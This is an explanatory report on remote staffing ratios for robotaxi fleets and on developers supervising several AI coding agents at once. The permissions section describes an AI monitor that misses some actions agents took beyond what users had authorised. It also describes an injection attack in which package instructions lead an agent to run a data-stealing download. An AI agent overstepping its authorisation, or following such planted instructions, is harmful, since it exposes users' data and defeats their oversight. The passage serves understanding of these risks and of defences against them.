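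In August 2023, after some of Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, the company agreed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to halve its fleet. If Cruise kept the same staff, that doubled the number of remote assistants per car. Cruise lost its permit that autumn over a separate incident, in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver had hit the person, and over claims that it had misrepresented the crash to the DMV.

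### One remote safety officer for three taxis in China

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a safety officer aboard any taxi that is not fully autonomous. A fully autonomous taxi may have a remote safety officer instead, but only in designated areas and with the city government's approval. There must be at least one remote officer for every three taxis. Local authorities may set stricter requirements.

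At that ratio, a company with 300 taxis on the road needs 100 remote officers on duty. To staff those desks around the clock, it would have to employ about 420 officers, or 1.4 per taxi. That is nearly as many as Cruise's 1.5 workers per taxi, who did far more kinds of work.

The officers also have a different job from Cruise's assistants. In January 2025 the ministry's research institute, 交通运输部科学研究院, described the job in *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范编制说明*, its notes on a draft industry standard. During normal operation, the officer has to monitor the vehicle and its surroundings. If something goes wrong, the officer reports it and, depending on how serious it is, takes control, has the car pull over or works with staff on the ground. The 1:3 ratio excludes field safety officers and customer service staff because their roles are separate.

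Officers watch the cars continuously and drive them remotely as a backup, so the ratio of three cars per person reflects a different kind of work from a request desk's, not just more caution. An officer who takes control of one car also has to leave the other two unwatched or hand them to a colleague.

No later national rule seems to have changed the ratio. The research institute still cited it in 2025, and translators at Georgetown University had found no final version of the trial guidelines by October that year. In August 2026 China announced its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) describes its requirements for risk management, testing and the handover between car and driver, but mentions no staffing ratio.

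Chinese companies are aiming for many more cars per worker. Pony.ai told investors in August 2025 that it expected to have one remote assistant for every 30 cars by the end of that year. These assistants may do a different job from the ministry's safety officers. If the job is the same, the company would need cities to accept ten times as many cars per person as in the guideline. The research institute consulted Baidu, DiDi, Pony.ai and WeRide for its draft standard and found that their operating practices differed, so one company's ratio is a poor guide to the others'.

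### What Waymo's 43 to one leaves out

In February 2026 Waymo said that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. California legislators were still using these figures in June, and Waymo does not seem to have published newer ones. Waymo treated its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential in its letter to Senator Markey, so the ratio of 43 is an outside calculation from those figures, not a limit that Waymo has said it follows.

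This ratio is nominal because it counts cars that are charging, parked or under repair. Waymo has not said how many cars are on the road at once, but the number can be estimated from the fleet's mileage. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. The table shows how many cars are needed to cover that distance at different average speeds, including stops at traffic lights.

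| Average speed | Cars driving at once | Cars driving per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2,380 | 34 |
| 15 mph | 1,590 | 23 |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 17 |

These are averages over the whole week. More cars are presumably out on a Friday evening, and more agents may be working too, since Waymo plans staffing by city and time of day.

Each of the 70 agents handles only the kinds of request they are certified for. Checking whether a passenger has left a car dirty takes less training than suggesting a path around an obstacle. Crashes and conversations with the police go to the specialist Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States. Waymo includes this team in the 70 but does not give its size. If it had ten people on duty, each would cover 300 vehicles for the most serious events. If several crashes happened at once, callers might have to wait for a specialist even while other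 agents were idle.

The ratio leaves out field staff. Waymo describes its remote agents as a relatively small portion of the people who support the fleet, who also include mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards. The number of remote workers also depends on whether people on a break are counted. May Mobility gives its remote staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. If Waymo did the same and its 70 remote agents included people on a break, about 62 would be working at any one time.

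### How much help 70 people can give

If each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, an agent who never pauses can answer 120 an hour. At that rate, 70 agents can answer 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 for each of the 3,000 vehicles. But agents who were already busy all the time would never catch up after a burst of requests, so the table also shows how many requests they could answer if they were busy 70% of the time, the level above which drone operators' performance fell.

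| Time per request | Requests per vehicle per hour, agents always busy | Requests per vehicle per hour, agents 70% busy | Time between one vehicle's requests at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5.6 | 3.9 | 15 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 2.0 | 31 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 hours |

If only half the fleet is driving, each of those cars can request help twice as often without adding to the agents' workload. So a ratio of 43 cars to one agent leaves room for quite a lot of help. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If every ride led to one 30-second request, each agent would spend 17 minutes an hour answering requests.

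We can't conclude from the ratio that Waymo's cars need help less often than Cruise's did. For each agent on duty, Waymo's cars drive a combined 340 miles or so every hour. If they asked for help every four to five miles, as Cruise's did, each agent would receive 68 to 85 requests an hour. At 30 seconds per request, the agent would be busy for about 34 to 43 minutes of every hour. At 50 seconds, an hour's requests would take about 57 to 71 minutes, so agents would barely keep up or would fall behind.

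Waymo's cars may well need much less help than that. The company says software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile and that staffing will change accordingly. If the fleet doubled to 6,000 cars while requests per mile halved, the same 70 agents could support it with the same workload, and the ratio would rise to about 86 cars per agent.

Outsiders cannot check this, because none of the seven companies that Senator Markey asked would disclose how often its cars need help. Waymo argues that the raw number would be misleading because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. May Mobility says the companies' figures aren't comparable without a standard definition. These are fair objections to counting requests, but they would not apply to measuring the minutes that remote staff spend helping per hour of driving. That measure would also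 show directly how many people a fleet needs.

The official statistics don't measure how often remote workers help the cars. A 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly described intervening around 30 times a day in 2021. Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The letter calls the discrepancy unexplained, but a difference in definitions could account for much of it. In California, a disengagement meant that the car's self-driving mode switched off, so requests for remote advice didn't count if the car stayed in that mode.

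In April 2026 the DMV replaced disengagement reports with, among other things, reports of "immobilizations". An immobilization occurs when a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. Companies must report how long the car was stopped and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. These reports will show when remote assistance failed, but not how much assistance the cars received when it worked.

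### Taking cars off the road when staff are busy

A company can also change the ratio from hour to hour by adjusting the number of cars. Zoox says in its letter that it tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are. If they are too busy, it makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre.

Suppose four workers support 100 cars and are busy 90% of the time. If the company takes 25 cars out of service and the rest need help as often as before, the workers will be busy about 68% of the time. Removing cars is much faster than hiring, since Motional's remote staff take about 60 days to train. But it works only if the company acts before the cars get stuck. A car with a passenger aboard has to finish its trip, and one that has already stopped in a junction still needs a worker's attention.

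Regulators can use the same method. Before April 2026, the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. Now it can also limit the company's fleet size, operating area or operating hours. If a company answers too slowly, the DMV can reduce its fleet to a size its staff can handle, without deciding how many robotaxis each worker should cover.

### How California dropped its ratio

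California state senator Dave Cortese's bill, *SB 1246*, originally required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. Later amendments loosened this to one for every five. Cortese argued that remote workers were responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time and that firefighters could not wait for them. The bill's sponsor, the service workers' union SEIU, pointed to a power cut in December 2025 that stopped Waymo's cars across San Francisco. The union also wanted the new jobs to be in the United States, since driverless cars replace American drivers.

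The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected that the ratio ignored how often cars request help. It also objected that the ratio treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike, although a remote driver can control only one car at a time. The industry's trade association asked legislators to wait to see how well a new rule worked. Since July 2026, that rule has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

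In June 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) recommended removing the ratio. It cited the Coventry monitoring experiment as support for one worker per five cars, but also as evidence that wider ratios were still safe. The experiment can't settle the matter for a company like Waymo, because its participants watched every car continuously and helped none of them, while Waymo's agents help cars without watching them continuously. It applies more directly to China's remote safety officers, who do watch their cars. The result is awkward for them because participants with only three vehicles tended to micromanage.

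The committee's better argument was that a ratio based on today's cars would soon be out of date. The bill the governor signed on 30 September 2026 contains no ratio. From July 2028, a company's staffing must allow remote workers to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested", according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026).

### A number, a duty or no rule

Other countries have mostly not set a limit either. Germany's 2021 law requires a human "technical supervisor" who can approve a driverless vehicle's manoeuvres or switch it off, but it does not limit how many vehicles that person may cover. The German ordinance on remote driving does, in practice, limit each person to one vehicle at a time. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed companies to run cars with no responsible user aboard, and leaves the details to later regulations.

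Japan's transport ministry, 国土交通省, sets no ratio of vehicles to remote workers in its vehicle safety guideline, *自動運転車の安全確保に関するガイドライン* (2025). A company must instead explain its arrangements for breakdowns and emergencies, and how it will handle situations the software may be unable to judge, such as a police officer's directions. Before applying for approval, it must also record each time a person had to intervene manually, with the aim of eliminating such interventions. According to the guideline, software takes over only a driver's routine duties, which don't include helping injured people after a crash. A company therefore needs some staff for this even if its cars never need remote advice. Separate rules under traffic law cover the people who supervise the vehicles.

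The United States has no federal rule on the number of cars per remote worker. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for legislation on where remote staff work, their qualifications, latency and reporting, but the plans did not include a cap on vehicles per worker.

The main advantage of a fixed ratio is that an inspector can check it by counting people and cars, without access to confidential data. It also forces a company to keep people in reserve. The table compares four ratios for a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars on the road. On a normal day, each car needs 30 seconds of help every half-hour. In the emergency scenario, 500 cars stop at once and each needs two minutes of help.

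| Cars per worker | Example | Workers on duty | Share of time busy on a normal day | Time to help all 500 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Chinese guideline | 334 | 5% | 4 minutes |
| 5 | California's dropped proposal | 200 | 8% | 6 minutes |
| 20 | Cruise, upper figure | 50 | 33% | 20 minutes |
| 43 | Waymo, nominal | 24 | 69% | 42 minutes |

The narrow ratios clear the streets quickly, but companies must pay workers who have almost nothing to do on a normal day. If those workers only answer requests, they may also become inattentive, as people did in the boredom experiments. A company could get some of the same protection more cheaply by training other staff to help in an emergency, but a fixed ratio doesn't account for that training or for cars that rarely need help.

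A duty to staff adequately avoids these problems, but it works only if "adequate" is well defined. Taken literally, California's requirement to respond immediately to all calls would mean one worker per car, because any smaller group could be fully occupied when another call comes in. The DMV or the courts will have to decide how many seconds count as immediate. The law also excuses a company when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off its cars, which could happen in the same disaster that strands them.

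California also requires each company to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions in its own hazard analysis and capacity planning, so a company that plans for 50 stranded cars has to provide less than one that plans for 500. To make this requirement enforceable, a regulator would need to review the company's estimate and set a measurable target, such as answering 95% of the cars' requests within ten seconds and all of them within two minutes. The existing 30-second rule is easy to measure, but it covers calls from emergency officials, not requests from the cars.

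## When a whole fleet asks for help at once

A company can staff its request desk for average demand as long as its cars need help at different times. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, the desk receives about 17 requests a minute on average, and more than 30 in only about one minute in a thousand.

Correlated exceptions occur in many units at once because of a shared cause. If a blackout makes all 1,000 cars in a fleet request help within ten minutes, the desk receives an average of 100 requests a minute. A large fleet loses its usual advantage from pooling in this case, because a fleet ten times as large produces ten times as many requests at once.

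Shared causes differ in whether remote staff can still do anything about them:

| Where the cause lies | Example | Can remote staff help? |
|---|---|---|
| The outside world | A blackout turns off the traffic lights | Yes, but there are too few of them |
| The network | A crowd overloads the mobile phone network | Not while the cars are cut off |
| The central service | The servers that link cars and staff fail | Not until engineers restore the link |
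| Software on every car | An update contains a fault | Only if someone or something detects the fault |

One event can combine several of these. An earthquake could cut the power, knock out phone masts and block roads within a minute.

An early warning came in June 2022, when a group of Cruise's cars stopped together and blocked a San Francisco street. In August 2023 several more stopped in the city's North Beach district during a music festival, and Cruise blamed an overloaded phone network. Both groups were small enough to clear within hours.

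### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company set up these confirmations early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

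The first signals went dark around noon. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. But firefighters who reached the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to call some cars back because its own depots had lost power.

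At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars remained stopped at dark junctions. Drivers got stuck behind them on streets the blackout had already jammed. Mission Local (2025) reported groups of up to five stalled Waymos.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. during the blackout but did not immediately cancel trips already under way, because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, a manager explained at a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco. The city received most of its reports of driverless cars in trouble between 6 and 8 p.m., although some of those cars may have stalled earlier. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's leadership to ask them to take the cars off the road immediately, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during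 S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the same figure. That is more cars than were in the area, so the figure counts stops rather than cars.

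Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion or another driver's erratic behaviour. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than four successful crossings for each long stop. A fleet can therefore get through most junctions and still cause jams, because one stopped car delays everyone behind it.

After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Someone had to go and move the car after the others, and SFCTA counts at least 63 of these retrievals. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved two more cars, but the city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

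An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a stalled Waymo on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire, and a dispatcher trying to get that car moved was still on hold at 5:53. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., with one call lasting 53 minutes. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold.

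The hotline was a second queue with the same cause as the first, since more stalled cars meant more calls. Delays on the hotline also made the first queue harder to manage, because dispatchers knew which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire engine but couldn't tell Waymo while they were on hold.

Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. Its scale was new, but dispatchers had had trouble with the hotline before. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, they called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

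### The Wuhan stall

Apollo Go, the Chinese technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan by late 2024. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in the city began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Police said nobody was hurt, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

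*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. The trip normally took 20 minutes but lasted almost two hours. The passenger called customer service repeatedly without getting through. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a network issue. The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because of the traffic.

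Another passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and then got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). A different passenger pressed the button several times, but the system hung up each time. That passenger needed more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

The police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the findings of an investigation, but FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not explained the fault or said what it had changed. No official finding seems to have appeared since. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The messages about a network problem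 fit this explanation, and ifeng also describes a failure of the cloud system.

If that is right, Wuhan's problem was different from San Francisco's. Waymo's agents could help any car once they got to its request, so doubling the number of agents could have about doubled the number of requests answered. In Wuhan, extra remote staff might have had no way to reach the cars. If Baidu followed the Chinese guideline of one remote safety officer for every three taxis, it had far more remote staff per car than Waymo, but some passengers still waited nearly two hours.

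Extra staff might have helped in some cases. The car on the ring road pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded, so at least one car could apparently still receive a command. The others needed someone to drive out to them. If 20 crews had to clear 100 cars and each car took half an hour, including the journey, they would finish in two and a half hours.

In April the Chinese government stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars. Companies could not add robotaxis, start pilot projects or expand to other cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Three ministries also ordered the whole industry to improve its safety oversight. Yet Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reports that Pony.ai added about 250 cars in the two months to 24 May,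 and WeRide about 200 between late March and the end of April. The two companies may have used permits they already had.

The freeze has since eased. The government finished its safety review in late June and began issuing permits again in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go's cars reappeared in Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers, and by early August people could order them in three districts. The restart was still partial in September, when customers in one of those districts could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

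### How a surge strands 800 cars

The large request desk in the earlier queueing example had 20 agents for 1,000 cars, and each answer took a minute. Suppose a blackout makes each car ask for help after every ten minutes of driving, and the car stands still until it gets an answer.

The 20 agents give 20 answers a minute, or 1,200 an hour. Each answer lets one car drive for ten minutes, so once the queue has built up, 200 cars are driving at any moment. The other 800 are stopped, 20 of them with an agent and 780 in the queue. Since 20 cars start moving again every minute, each stop lasts about 40 minutes. The car then drives for ten minutes and rejoins the queue.

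The number of cars on the move depends only on the agents and the questions:

cars driving = answers per minute × minutes of driving per answer

This formula does not include fleet size. Once all the agents are busy, each additional car on the road only makes the queue longer.

The queue also builds up fast. If each car's requests come at random times, about 300 cars are standing still after five minutes, 500 after ten and nearly 700 after twenty. Recovery is slower. If the lights come back and the cars return to one request an hour, the agents need about an hour and a half to clear the queue, because the cars they release soon make new requests. The queue would clear faster if the waiting cars could detect that the lights are working and cancel their requests.

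San Francisco's blackout was much milder than this example, in part because Waymo's cars answer many of their own questions while they wait. The example is more useful for comparing remedies:

| Change | Cars driving | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 |
| 40 agents instead of 20 | 400 | 600 |
| Cars ask after 20 minutes instead of 10 | 400 | 600 |
| The company withdraws 500 cars | 200 | 300 |
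| The company withdraws 750 cars | 200 | 50 |
| Each answer serves five cars | about 910 | about 90 |

### Fewer cars and fewer questions

In this example, the company can take three-quarters of its fleet off the road and still have 200 cars driving, because the cars it withdraws would only have been queueing for help. Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that withdrawing cars is one of its responses when its remote staff are too busy.

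But Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after requests had begun to surge, and in the example most of the fleet would be standing still by then. Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It is also better to park the cars nearby first, because a car that drives back to a depot across the city may have to cross twenty dark junctions and ask for help at several of them.

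Letting cars handle more situations without help addresses the cause more directly. Waymo can now mark an area as having a power outage, and cars with this information send agents fewer questions about dark traffic signals. In the example, 20 agents could keep up only if the cars resolved about four out of five questions on their own.

But the confirmations exist because a car that misjudges a junction could hit someone. A blackout is also a hard time to drop them, because police officers may be directing traffic by hand, as they did at some junctions in San Francisco. A car that waits 40 minutes in a junction is dangerous too, though, so it makes sense for cars to ask less as the queue gets longer. Waymo's change covers only dark signals, and the next surge might come from a flood or an evacuation, which would raise different questions.

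A person can also answer for a group of cars. If an agent confirms that a junction's signals are out, every Waymo that arrives in the next few minutes can use that answer. Group commands give the operator of a drone swarm the same advantage. In the example, the agents could just about keep up if each answer served five cars. A mistake would then affect five cars too, but the company could spare a second agent to check each answer.

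### Which car to help first

Ranking requests changes who waits, though it doesn't shorten the queue. In the example, if agents answer in order of arrival, a car blocking a fire station waits 40 minutes like the others. If 20 of the 800 stationary cars are blocking emergency vehicles and the agents know which ones, they can answer all 20 in a minute. Waymo told the city that it had created a triage system. Such a system needs a hotline that someone answers or a direct feed from the emergency services. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices to its software, but Waymo's representative couldn't commit to this at the hearing.

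Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Smith argues that this kind of gridlock may be hard to clear if a company treats each car separately instead of as part of one system. Suppose car A is waiting to cross a junction that car B is blocking, and A's request is first in the queue. An agent tells A to go, but A can't move. By the time B has left, the traffic has changed and A has to send another request, so the agent's time was wasted. If the software detected that B was in A's way, it would send B's request to an agent first.

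Smith suspects that poor handling of requests can cause longer delays than a lack of staff alone. As in the example with A and B, each wasted answer comes back as a new request and makes the queue longer, so the traffic has more time to change before the next answer. Smith was speculating about Waymo, which has not published how it orders its queue.

### Reserve staff and places to stop

The fleet in the example would need about 91 agents to keep up with every request, and they would all be constantly busy. Keeping 71 extra people on duty around the clock would take about 300 employees. Customer service or depot staff with some training could answer simple questions, such as whether a traffic signal is dark, but they would have to start within minutes because half of the cars are standing still after ten minutes.

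Waymo's agents serve all its cities from one pool. During a surge in San Francisco, agents who would otherwise be helping cars in Phoenix can help there instead, but the cars in Phoenix may then wait longer too. Waymo said at the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of how long drones wait for their operators, wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

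Reserve staff can't help if the link to the cars fails, as it may have in Wuhan. A car that can get out of traffic by itself does much less harm, whatever made it stop. Zhu said the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over. Waymo says its cars can do this if they lose contact with remote staff, but in San Francisco they apparently had contact and were waiting for a slow answer. A time limit could solve this. A car that got no answer within, say, 30 seconds would treat the connection as lost and look for a place to park. This would work best early in a surge, while the car still had room to move.

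Smith has proposed a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. The industry reserves "level 4" for cars that can reach that condition without a person's help. If a car instead pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, in Smith's view it arguably belongs in level 3, the class for cars that need a person to take over. Under this standard, a company could not say a car had reached safety just because it had stopped.

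### What regulators have done

SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a company's fleet grows. It also asked that companies test these plans in exercises with the city, including road exercises if the city requests them. Cummings and Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman wanted proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

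The state has so far asked for less. In May 2026, while reviewing Waymo's expansion plan, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked for its procedures for protecting riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders, and the staff approved the expansion in August, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout. The staff replied that they could judge only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements, and that the DMV was responsible for road safety.

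A company could run a drill to find out how many cars would end up in a traffic lane, which a written plan can't show. In a small area at a quiet hour, it could stop answering its cars for ten minutes and count how many park out of the way.

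## People running several AI agents at once

A developer who gives an AI agent a programming task has little to do until the agent finishes or asks a question, and many fill the time by starting another agent. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly work this way, usually because they would otherwise be waiting. The developers estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several agents at once, 49% with one and 6% without AI.

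Suppose a developer has to fix a bug, add a button that exports a table, and write tests for an older feature. The developer starts an agent for each task in a separate window. A few minutes later, the agent fixing the bug asks which of two behaviours is correct, and the developer answers. When the export button is ready, the developer tries it, reads the new code and asks for a correction. The last step is to merge the code, or add it to the version everyone shares. Developers usually do this through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague can comment on and approve.

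A developer running several agents has to answer any requests for permission to take risky actions, steer the agents and review their results. Steering includes planning the work, answering questions and correcting mistakes. An agent sits idle while it waits for permission or an answer, but the developer can review finished code later. During 2026, automatic approval removed many permission requests, and developers handed some steering and review to agents that manage or check other agents.

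### Permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. A developer running three agents got these requests from all three. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users were careless. But when Claude Code presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time, so they either read plans more closely or found more to object to.

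Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study to see whether people would catch a dangerous request. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have been hardly better than using the check alone.

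The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default. The decline during the session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

Many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent do everything without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

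On 14 August 2026, the automatic check, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. The agent can freely read files and edit those in its own project. A separate AI model assesses riskier actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might make a bad action sound reasonable. If the model blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

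At the company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block. A developer there who runs ten sessions a day would have a block in about one of them, and the agent might get past it without help. Permission requests therefore now do little to limit how many agents one person can run.

The check still makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it missed about nine (17%). In most of these cases, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

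Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the check also let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the larger test. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and describes an attack that auto mode might miss because the agent would seem to be doing its job. A software package could include instructions to download files before running its tests, using a program that secretly steals data.

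### Steering

Automatic approval doesn't help when an agent needs a decision or information from the user. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to ask for passwords or other access (12%).

The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, but by early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Because neglect time, the time an agent can be left to work alone, varies so much, the number of agents one person can steer depends heavily on the task. Newer agents may also work longer before stopping.

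New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. They did so most often to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary, instead of approving every step. That is plausible, but the rate doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

The developers Long and colleagues interviewed tried to prepare the work so that they would have to steer the agents less. Nine had written reusable instructions. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not change the same files. One developer had found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another. Half kept written records of what each agent had done, because it is hard to resume a task after switching away from it, and one developer couldn't remember what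 they had asked an agent to do.

The developers still overlooked agents that needed attention. They most consistently missed questions and error messages, and some agents sat idle until the developer happened to look at the right window.

Eight of the 14 people typically ran three sessions at once. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, though one described handing small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. All 14 worked for the same research organisation, and half were doctoral students on internships, so three may not be the usual number elsewhere.

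According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The figure doesn't distinguish between someone who answered one question and someone who rewrote half the change.

### A dashboard for several agents

Long and colleagues built a tool called ParallelPilot to help with planning and monitoring. Before the agents start, it works out which jobs depend on each other or would change the same files, and suggests an order. While the agents work, it records what each one does, and a dashboard shows which are running, which have finished and which need attention. The developer still answers each agent's questions and inspects its results in that agent's own window.

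In August 2026, 16 developers tried ParallelPilot. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each had 20 minutes for each of two small software projects, using ParallelPilot for one and only the ordinary tools for the other. Half used ParallelPilot first. Each project had six tickets, or written requests for a change.

| Average per person | Ordinary tools | With ParallelPilot |
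|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

People completed 63% more tickets per minute, while the peak number of agents rose by about one, or 41%, so the extra agent probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Better planning may explain some of it, since people who reported the largest improvements in planning and coordination also tended to have the largest gains in throughput. Those who reported the largest improvements in monitoring felt more efficient, but the researchers detected no matching gain in throughput. These patterns are only suggestive because the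 study had just 16 people.

The improvements in the last two rows were not statistically significant. A study this small could have missed a modest effect, but the contrast with the other ratings is large. Long and colleagues' explanation is that a dashboard can show that an agent has stopped but not whether its approach is right. Nine of the 16 participants said ParallelPilot made verifying the results neither easier nor harder, and three found it easier without the tool.

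The dashboard may even have made some developers less familiar with their agents' work. When they worked without it, they had to check each window to work out what each agent was doing, which refreshed their memory. One participant spoke of "giving up my internal representation" when using the dashboard, and another of not thinking as hard. A developer who hasn't followed an agent's work has more to catch up on when the agent goes wrong.

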